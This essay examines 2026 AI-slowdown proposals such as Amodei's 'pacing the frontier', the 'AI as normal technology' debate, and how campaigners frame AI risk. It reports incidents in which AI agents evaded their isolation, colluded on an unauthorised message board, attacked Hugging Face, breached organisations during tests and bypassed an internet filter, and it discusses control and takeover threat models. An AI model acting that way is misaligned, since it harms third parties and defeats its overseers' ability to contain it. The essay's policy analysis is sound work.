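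In January 2026 Amodei called humanity's passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The following month Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

"Pacing" became the main term that summer. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that the world lacked the tools to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to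 slow down yet. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Fortune (2026) called their language careful and slightly vague.

In August Senator Bernie Sanders described the letter as a call for "a pause button". In his own letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, which Mowshowitz reprints, he asked them to pause immediately and quoted their companies' promises. Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise he quoted, but his case against OpenAI was stronger. In 2025 OpenAI had said that if its models' capabilities reached a "critical" level, it would halt development until it had strong safeguards in place. Days before Mowshowitz wrote, OpenAI invoked that threshold for a new model, Astra. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but Altman still intended to release it soon. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how good those precautions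 were.

Amodei's September essay went further than the employees' letter. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, but he said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The same month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

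In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wanted developers to slow it down as well as steer it. He had not suggested slowing down when he earlier compared AI to a bus.

Amodei proposed that after a company trains a much more capable model, it should wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) explains that under his proposal, regulators could also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He gave no values for the thresholds and wanted a qualified agency to set them. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the main training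 of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei described these steps as experiments and said the delay was not a response to any incident.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who acts | What triggers it | What stops | For how long | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | all AI laboratories | nothing; starts at once | training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | at least six months | no named body |
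| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | all governments | nothing; starts at once | all large training runs | indefinitely | governments, by tracking chips |
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | the company | capabilities outrun safety measures | further scaling or release | until safety measures catch up | mainly the company |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | not specified | nothing; starts at once | development of superintelligence | until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | not specified |
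| Employees' letter, July 2026 | US government, with other countries | not specified | nothing yet | not specified | tools not yet developed |
| Amodei, September 2026 | companies, then governments | safety work falls behind | nothing completely; capabilities advance more slowly | not specified | evaluators inside companies |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | US Congress | the bill becomes law | superintelligence; other advanced development | permanently; until federal rules exist | federal authorities |
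| Amodei, November 2026: waiting period | US Congress | a much more capable model | its use in building the next one | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extends it | evaluators inside companies |
| Amodei, November 2026: thresholds | US Congress and an agency | capabilities pass a threshold without matching safety | training or release | until safety improves | government or licensed testers |

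The largest substantive difference is whether anything has to stop now. The 2023 letter would have stopped some training immediately, while the employees in 2026 asked only for the means to slow down later. The proposals also differ in what allows work to restart. A six-month pause can end on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has made AI safer. The superintelligence prohibition and Amodei's thresholds end only when developers meet a condition, so they could last a week or decades.

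Some other differences are mostly in the wording. If a regulator blocks a company from training a model until its safety improves, that company has to pause. Amodei's thresholds therefore resemble the "coordinated pausing" of 2023 and the pledge that Anthropic dropped, except that a government agency would enforce them. In that respect, what he called pacing went further than the pause his company had promised. His six-week delay is also a pause, though only of one activity at one company.

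Amodei may reject a pause because he thinks it would be a mistake, or only because he thinks it is infeasible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove one of Amodei's reasons to continue, his fear that authoritarian states will build AI first. He would still have two others, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. If those were enough for him to reject even a universal pause, he would disagree with its supporters about the danger as well as about what is practical.

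Proposals that use the same phrase can also differ in practice. Anthropic promised evaluators access like an employee's. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) reports that six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, have worked at the company since mid-October. Mowshowitz welcomes this but says the laboratories, partly to protect their intellectual property, have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

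### How fast is "pacing"?

Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing AI to stepping on a car's brakes. He said pacing it means keeping the brakes working and not attaching a rocket engine that takes the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least not without a way to turn the engine off. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the employees' letter, said that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

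Eth and Ball were therefore talking about preventing a future acceleration. A voter who hears "slow down AI" will probably imagine progress falling below its present speed. Amodei's September essay can easily be read the same way, although he said that progress would still seem fast. In the same exchange, another commenter pointed out that nobody had explained how to pace AI or measure its speed limit, and that a pause raised roughly the same questions.

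Amodei's waiting period fits Eth and Ball's description. Samuel Hammond expects automated research to produce, at least once a day, leaps that now take three to six months. Suppose each model helps to build the next, and a new one now takes 120 days. If automation cut that to one day, a company could go from about three models a year to 365. A 60-day wait would make each cycle last 61 days, allowing about six models a year. A 90-day wait would allow about four, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait about 24.

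On these invented figures, the proposed law would prevent most of the acceleration, but progress would still be faster than it is now. Ball says he wants this outcome. The result also supports a critic, Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI, who said in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from dramatically accelerating. The calculation could overstate how strict the law is, because companies could use older models to improve their next one during the wait, and each new model might be a larger advance than today's.

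Sanders also used a driving metaphor, saying that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes rather than ease up on the gas pedal. Ball thinks things will probably go extremely well with even moderate prudence, so for him slowing down is enough. Neither metaphor is evidence about how close the danger is.

Other critics worried about who would control the speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but did not think the industry should regulate itself. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's November proposals, but said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Alek Westover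 and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubted that regulators could reliably tell which models were dangerous, and feared that companies would carry on as before with official approval.

### Did the new word make the idea respectable?

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz partly credits the new word for the letter's wide support. He says two other choices also helped: the organisers asked for preparation rather than immediate action, and they did not spell out the full scale of the danger. People could therefore sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. Because the organisers made all three choices at once, we can't tell from the number of signatures how much the word contributed.

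Comments by two signatories suggest that the modest request mattered a great deal, though neither said that the word "pause" would have put him off. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse at roughly 40 per cent. He would have preferred the letter to talk about avoiding catastrophe instead of realising AI's potential, but thought the letter was probably close to the best possible for such a broad consensus. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, said he signed simply because he agreed with the statement.

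The new name probably doesn't explain Musk's support, since he had already signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026), he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding releases is less than either the 2023 letter or Amodei's essay asked for. Altman committed OpenAI to accepting outside evaluators, but did not say how much its research should slow.

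Faster progress is another explanation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the momentum in July to a summer of unsettling leaps in capability. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models had gone in four years from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The employees' letter was about automating AI research, which could reasonably have seemed a distant problem in 2023.

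By September there had also been a prominent incident, a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents during a test of their hacking skills. Amodei said this attack and the growing use of AI to build AI had convinced him that progress must slow. These two reasons are better evidence of what persuaded him than a shift in vocabulary he never mentions, although people don't always know or admit why they change their minds, and he had commercial reasons to present his company as responsible.

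The people making the request had changed too. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the signatories in July included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter. Leaders of the companies that would have to slow down are harder to dismiss as uninformed than outside critics, though easier to accuse of self-interest. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) later attributed the good timing of Amodei's essay to the hacking incidents, a researcher's much-discussed resignation from Anthropic, and the large lead of two American companies, which made a slowdown seem less risky.

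Government policy had also made restraint less unusual. Fortune reported that the Trump administration had restricted several advanced models in the two months before the letter, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company already facing unpredictable restrictions might prefer an agreed system, whatever it was called.

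The word "pacing" doesn't seem to be the main reason the idea gained support, because some politicians also backed proposals with harsher names. Sanders demanded a pause in August, and he and Casar proposed a ban in September. Two politicians don't show that these ideas were widely acceptable, but they suggest that events encouraged several kinds of restraint at once. The new name also didn't persuade Trump or the Chinese commentators who rejected Amodei's plan.

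Journalists did take up the word "pace". It appeared in four of the five headlines that The AI Daily Brief listed, those from Bloomberg, NBC News, Politico and The Information, while Reuters wrote about managing risks. Yet The Next Web's headline was about a way to "slow AI down", and Axios wrote of an "AI pause or pacing mechanism". In 2023, Platformer had headlined its newsletter about the pause letter *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. So some readers read about slowing down in both years, whichever word the letter's organisers had chosen.

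The name probably helped in a more limited way. It let Amodei ask for slower progress without endorsing the pause he had dismissed, and it let companies support the idea without promising to stop anything. But the smaller immediate demand, the faster progress and the incidents explain more of the change in 2026. The organisers could probably have won much of the same support if they had called the idea "preparing for a possible pause".

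### What the polls can show

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times in October 2026 (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), 64 per cent said development was too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten people wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. Someone who thinks development is too fast could support a pause, a waiting period or only stricter tests.

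CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, who generally wanted to slow AI down, though very few wanted to stop it completely. This fits the idea that a smaller demand gets more support, but it doesn't show that softer wording has the same effect, because slowing and stopping are different policies.

Polls by campaigners warrant more caution. For *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), pollsters asked voters to choose between two overall visions of AI development, and the campaign reported the result as a rejection of the "race to replace". Voters choosing between two packages may dislike one part of the losing package and have no opinion about the rest, in which case the campaign's name for that package covers more than they rejected.

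None of these results compares the same proposal under different names. Researchers could test this by describing Amodei's waiting period in identical terms to three randomly chosen groups, but calling it a "pause" for one group, a "slowdown" for another and "pacing" for the third. If about half of people supported it, each group would need roughly 1,570 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

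Other groups should see only the name and say how long they think the measure would last and what it would stop. If "pacing" got more support than "pause" in these groups but not among people who had read the full terms, those who saw only the name probably imagined a weaker policy. If "pacing" got more support in both cases, the name itself would be making the proposal more attractive. The researchers should also ask how respectable the measure seems, as well as whether people support it.

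Researchers would learn little from a survey of the public about why employees signed the letter in July. They could instead show AI workers versions of the letter that differ in a single word and ask whether they would sign. But many of these workers have now seen the original and may associate "pacing" with colleagues they respect. If they preferred the "pacing" version, the reason might be who had already signed it rather than what the word means.

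## What follows from calling AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that how fast companies improve their models matters less than how people use them. The essay's title became the name of a camp. People who argue over a pause or pacing assume that the speed of improvement matters.

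### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor or dull. They use the word to reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that will determine its own future. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have shown what they were arguing against.

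"AI as Normal Technology" treats the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a recommendation. It describes today's AI as a tool, and predicts that AI will change the economy over decades, however fast the models improve, because companies must turn models into useful products and organisations must then change how they work. Electric power, for example, did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

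Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, where its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control because a capable system gains power only if someone gives it access. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

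"AI as Normal Technology" recommends keeping AI under control mainly by managing how people deploy it, without drastic new policies. Its prediction that AI will spread slowly depends partly on people following this advice, because much of the expected delay comes from regulators, liability law and cautious managers. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the systems themselves. If a government abolished the relevant regulations and liability laws, the prediction would be less secure even though the technology had not changed.

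### Resilience or restriction

"AI as Normal Technology" mainly recommends resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. The rival policy, which the paper calls nonproliferation, limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on publishing models.

"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience partly because a model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. The paper therefore recommends relying on spam filters, secure browsers and staff training, and guarding against biological weapons by screening orders for dangerous materials. AI can help with such defences, and defenders lose that help if governments restrict AI.

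They also think restriction would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If restriction did work, a few companies would gain more power, and a flaw in one popular model could affect everyone who relied on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Finally, they say a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

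### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI causes human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the summer of 2025, the group published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It expects automated AI research to start a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years.

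This loop would bypass most of the obstacles described in the original essay because it would run inside AI companies, which can use a new model immediately, and wouldn't depend on adoption by hospitals or courts. The resulting systems might then overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. The group agrees that progress would be continuous, but points out that continuous progress can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

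It also argues that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler". The company took Grok down briefly, and millions of people kept using it afterwards.

On control, the group compares a hostile superintelligence to a foreign intelligence service. A good password protects against ordinary criminals but not against a determined state. Spy agencies therefore also check that their own agents are loyal, and the group thinks developers will similarly need AI systems that actually share human aims.

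Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the reply mostly didn't address their argument. They argued that a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they acknowledged that they could be wrong, and were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. In a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement.

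The two camps had already agreed on much of this in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both camps said that AI is normal until strong AGI exists, and that things would not be normal if someone built and deployed it within ten years. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon. So the camps disagree more about how long AI will remain normal than about what it is now.

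### The evidence from 2026

Outside the AI companies, adoption has mostly been gradual. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

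Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result if writing code was never the main bottleneck.

The AI Futures Project suggested measuring how much AI matters to users by what they pay for it. Growth on that measure has been very fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026).

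AI companies have also automated their own work quickly. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work.

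There is little sign so far that this automation has made the models improve faster. The best score on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The loop may still come, but these results suggest that research judgement remains a bottleneck.

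High benchmark scores don't favour either camp, because both had said that AI might match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Tests of persuasion are more informative, because Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted an earlier test of this kind, arguing that people often give to charity voluntarily. The new result weakens their prediction but doesn't clearly refute it.

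The strongest evidence against them concerns control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

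Narayanan and Kapoor place most of the risk in deployment, but these breaches happened during the companies' own tests, so slow adoption by customers gave no protection. A defender of the normal-technology view can reply that poor isolation and misconfigured tests are ordinary engineering failures. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, so Hugging Face's defences had partly worked. OpenAI then paused some training, much as the owners of the paperclip robot would have switched it off.

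In September, after the pause, another OpenAI agent bypassed an internet filter during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard. Their view now looks too optimistic for companies testing the most capable systems, though it may still be true for a bank that gives an agent narrow access to its records.

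### What the label adds to the facts

Two people who accept all these figures may still disagree because the label brings different precedents to mind. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. The AI Futures Project prefers a comparison with COVID-19, which some people in early March 2020 thought too speculative to worry about. Waiting for better evidence did little harm with the asteroid but a great deal with the virus. AI is more like the virus if the danger could grow faster than governments can respond.

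The word "normal" can also mislead. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan for Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), said that something on the scale of electricity still felt "pretty abnormal". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that systems as advanced as those Narayanan and Kapoor envisage would start a major debate about whether machines were conscious and deserved rights. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell welcomes the label as a potential catchphrase and expects it to cause "constructive misinterpretation". But a minister who knows only the essay's title may conclude that AI needs no new policy, although Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on risks, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

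The label also affects who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless there is specific evidence that it won't. Like other defaults, this leaves most of the persuading to people who disagree. The AI Futures Project objects that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain they were safe.

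Calling AI normal may also affect which agencies take charge. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Denmark can rely more on adapting existing rules if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if it is exceptional. A medical regulator would check diagnostic software and an aviation authority would check autopilots if AI is described as normal, while security agencies and diplomats would have a larger role if it is described as exceptional. None of the experiments described earlier tested the word "normal", so these effects of the label are inferences from the arguments.

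### Should companies be free to publish model weights?

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run or modify the model, and its developer can't recall that copy.

If AI is a normal technology, the case for allowing developers to publish their models is strong. Publication helps small companies compete with large ones, and it lets outside researchers look for flaws and defenders use the model too. A regulator would ask how much harm publication adds to what people can already do with other models and the internet, and would spend most of its effort on the places where attacks happen.

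If AI is abnormal, it matters more that publishing a model can't be undone, so a regulator would want tests before publication and the power to block it. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer virus that uses published models to break into machines and then runs on their processors. Someone who considers AI normal would see this as a reason to secure those machines, while someone who considers it abnormal would see a warning about publishing more capable models.

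The camps' positions are closer than their labels suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open publication might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend it "cautiously", with readiness to change course. The AI Futures Project doesn't want to ban open models while leaving corporate ones alone. It would rather regulate the leading companies first, because it expects them to reach a dangerous threshold long before open developers do. Both positions are compatible with a rule that permits most publication but requires stricter tests for models near the frontier. The camps would still disagree about how much evidence a regulator needs to refuse permission.

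### The cost of choosing the wrong label

| Governments treat AI as | If AI stays normal | If AI becomes abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| normal | benefits spread; existing agencies deal with most harm | agencies lack the power to stop a dangerous project; published weights can't be recalled |
| abnormal | power concentrates in a few companies; defenders and researchers lose access; people lose some freedom | governments have more time and control, if the restrictions work |

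An invented calculation shows how the choice depends on these costs. Suppose restriction costs 1 unit if AI stays normal, while failing to restrict costs 20 if AI becomes abnormal, and that restriction would prevent all of that harm. If q is the probability that AI becomes abnormal, restriction is better when

20q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

If restriction would prevent only a quarter of the harm, the condition becomes 5q > 1 − q, so q must exceed about 17 per cent.

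Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation because estimates of q often differ by orders of magnitude, and forecasters who put q at 0.5 and 50 per cent would reach opposite conclusions. They also think restriction could increase the risk of catastrophe, in which case no value of q would justify it. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and nobody treats this as a reason to ignore the risk. A government that declines to estimate q still has to choose a policy, and that policy will suit some values of q better than others.

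The objection that preparing for abnormal AI would do harm if AI turns out to be normal is strongest against licences and bans that protect large companies from competition, and weaker against limits on those companies themselves. The AI Futures Project argues that such limits, or a treaty between the United States and China, would reduce the concentration of power and the danger of misalignment. Its 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway self-improvement and delay superintelligence until 2040. Even with this slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Someone who expects AI to stay normal will find that future implausible and doubt that the two governments could achieve the unprecedented cooperation the plan requires.

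Governments can limit the harm from a wrong choice with measures that are useful under either description. In their joint statement, the two camps supported independent audits, public reports on safety and more technical expertise in government, and opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. They also wanted governments to watch for rapid, secret improvement inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's willingness to change course depends on such monitoring, because a government that learned of such improvement only when a company released the results might have little time to respond.

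## Should people who fear catastrophe argue in more familiar terms?

People who believe AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to say so when arguing for new laws. Some would describe the danger in terms voters and legislators already accept, such as faulty software or lost jobs. Others think this wins support for the wrong laws, and that people respond better when they hear what the speaker really fears.

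### The case for familiar terms

*Reframing the AI Risk*, a LessWrong post (Ruthenis, 2022), argues that warnings about AI fail partly because they aren't respectable. Films have made human-level AI sound like science fiction, and researchers remember earlier predictions that came to nothing. A researcher who privately accepts the danger may keep quiet to protect her career. The post proposes describing AI systems as software, without talk of agents. Large programs are hard to understand, contain bugs and security holes, and do what the programmer wrote instead of what she meant. Most people would agree that nobody should put a program they can't audit or repair in charge of critical infrastructure.

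The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people dismiss the danger because of how it sounds, before they have weighed the evidence.
2. Campaigners can truthfully describe the same danger as unreliable software.
3. People who accept that description will support measures that also make a catastrophe less likely.
4. Campaigners should therefore describe it that way.

Ruthenis admitted that the software description would encourage companies to test what they sell, but would not decisively address experiments inside their laboratories. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in a company's own test, makes this gap more serious. Commenters also doubted that the description was truthful enough. The word "bug" suggests that developers know what they want and need only program it more carefully, whereas training can produce behaviour that nobody wrote. One added that, under this description,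 AI would become a small part of computer security, which already gets too little investment.

The advice to lead with jobs and children goes further, because it changes which harm people hear about. In a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, those themes ranked first and extinction ranked last. The researchers expect everyday worries to create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risks.

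Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a related case for a broad coalition. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, while a pro-AI lobbying network had reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that people who fear extinction can't match the industry's power without allies, and that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, guided by whichever organised groups turn up. He concludes that people who fear extinction should join those who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres. He attributes all these grievances to the same cause, a few investors and executives who have enormous power and no guardrails.

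People in such a coalition can still be open about their fear of extinction. John Sherman, who runs a campaign group, wants to reach people by "side roads" such as data centres, but he also tells them that experts say AI could kill everybody. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that popular demands don't always make good policy, and that the resulting law may not address extinction. He thinks a badly run movement could also waste the field's two main assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

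### The case for saying it plainly

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that people who fear catastrophe should have the courage to name what they think is the real problem, which they can do politely. Soares is the president of MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. By his standard, someone lacks courage if she mainly fears superintelligence but tells an official only that AI might help terrorists make biological weapons.

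His argument, together with MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, comes to this:

1. Listeners are often readier to hear the speaker's real fear than she expects.
2. They become suspicious when her proposal is too small for the danger that motivates it.
3. Legislators will pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understand what it is meant to prevent.
4. People who fear extinction should therefore say so.

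Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares says it would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the bill's drafters to be explicit about extinction. One drafter concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken SB 1047 for an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance, who said it would entrench the existing companies. Soares thinks the politicians' mistake was understandable, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

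Soares admits that he and his friend each read these events as support for what they already believed. His evidence is weaker still because Cruz and Vance had no vote on the bill, which California's legislators passed, and the remarks he quotes are about regulation in general. In the comments, Soares recalls thinking at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the debate, though he warns that this might be hindsight.

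His other evidence is also anecdotal. At one dinner, a guest suggested that AI might help Iran develop nuclear material, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out. Before the book came out, Soares and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would endorse it in public. One commenter responded that the dinner showed which fears officials share but not how speakers should present them, and that improvements in AI had done the most to change minds in Washington.

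The campaign group ControlAI says it tells lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words". Its *2025 Impact report* claims briefings with more than 200 parliamentarians and a coalition of over 110 British lawmakers. These are the group's own figures, and they don't show how a softer message would have done. The lawmakers also recognised superintelligence as a "national security threat", a fairly familiar description.

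### Support for which law?

The two sides disagree most about whether support won by arguing about one problem can secure a law aimed at another. Suppose campaigners want to stop companies from training models above a certain size until an independent body judges them safe. They fear losing control of such models, but they campaign on jobs, and most legislators promise to act. The AI companies then offer to pay for retraining and a year's wages for anyone who loses a job to AI, if legislators drop the rule on training. A legislator whose voters worry about jobs has good reason to accept, because the money would help those voters directly, while the rule would do nothing about models that companies have already trained. The deal would give the campaigners what they asked for in public without reducing the danger they feared.

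Even if the rule passes, its stated purpose may affect how officials apply it. A company might ask to exempt a model it plans to use only in its own research. An official who thinks the rule protects jobs may see little harm in this, but a model that helps build its successors is the kind many of the campaigners fear most.

Invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose a plain campaign about extinction has a 10 per cent chance of winning the training rule. A campaign about jobs has a 50 per cent chance of winning some AI law, and t is the probability that this law includes an effective training rule. The jobs campaign is more likely to win the rule when

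0.5 × t > 0.1, which means t > 20 per cent.

Sherman is betting that t is high enough. MIRI fears that t is low, because it expects most legislation to be "ground down into ineffective compromises". Leicht also worries that t is low, but would rather rely on experts than on a popular movement of either kind.

The value of arguing in familiar terms depends partly on the issue. A limit on new data centres would please people who live near them and might also slow the training of AI models, while age checks on chatbots could protect children without affecting training at all. It also depends on what legislators know. A legislator who has heard that a rule restricting AI training is meant to prevent both job losses and catastrophe can see that money for retraining workers would address only the job losses.

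A coalition whose members are open about their fear of losing control of AI therefore has an advantage over a campaign that never mentions it. Soares himself allows for such a coalition when he suggests telling a senator what one believes and offering to work together where interests overlap. Ruthenis's proposal is harder to combine with candour because it depends on leaving out the part that sounds like science fiction.

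The calculation also leaves out what people learn from a failed campaign. Soares thinks SB 1047 did harm even though it never became law, because it implied that annual reports could more or less solve the problem.

### When does emphasis become deception?

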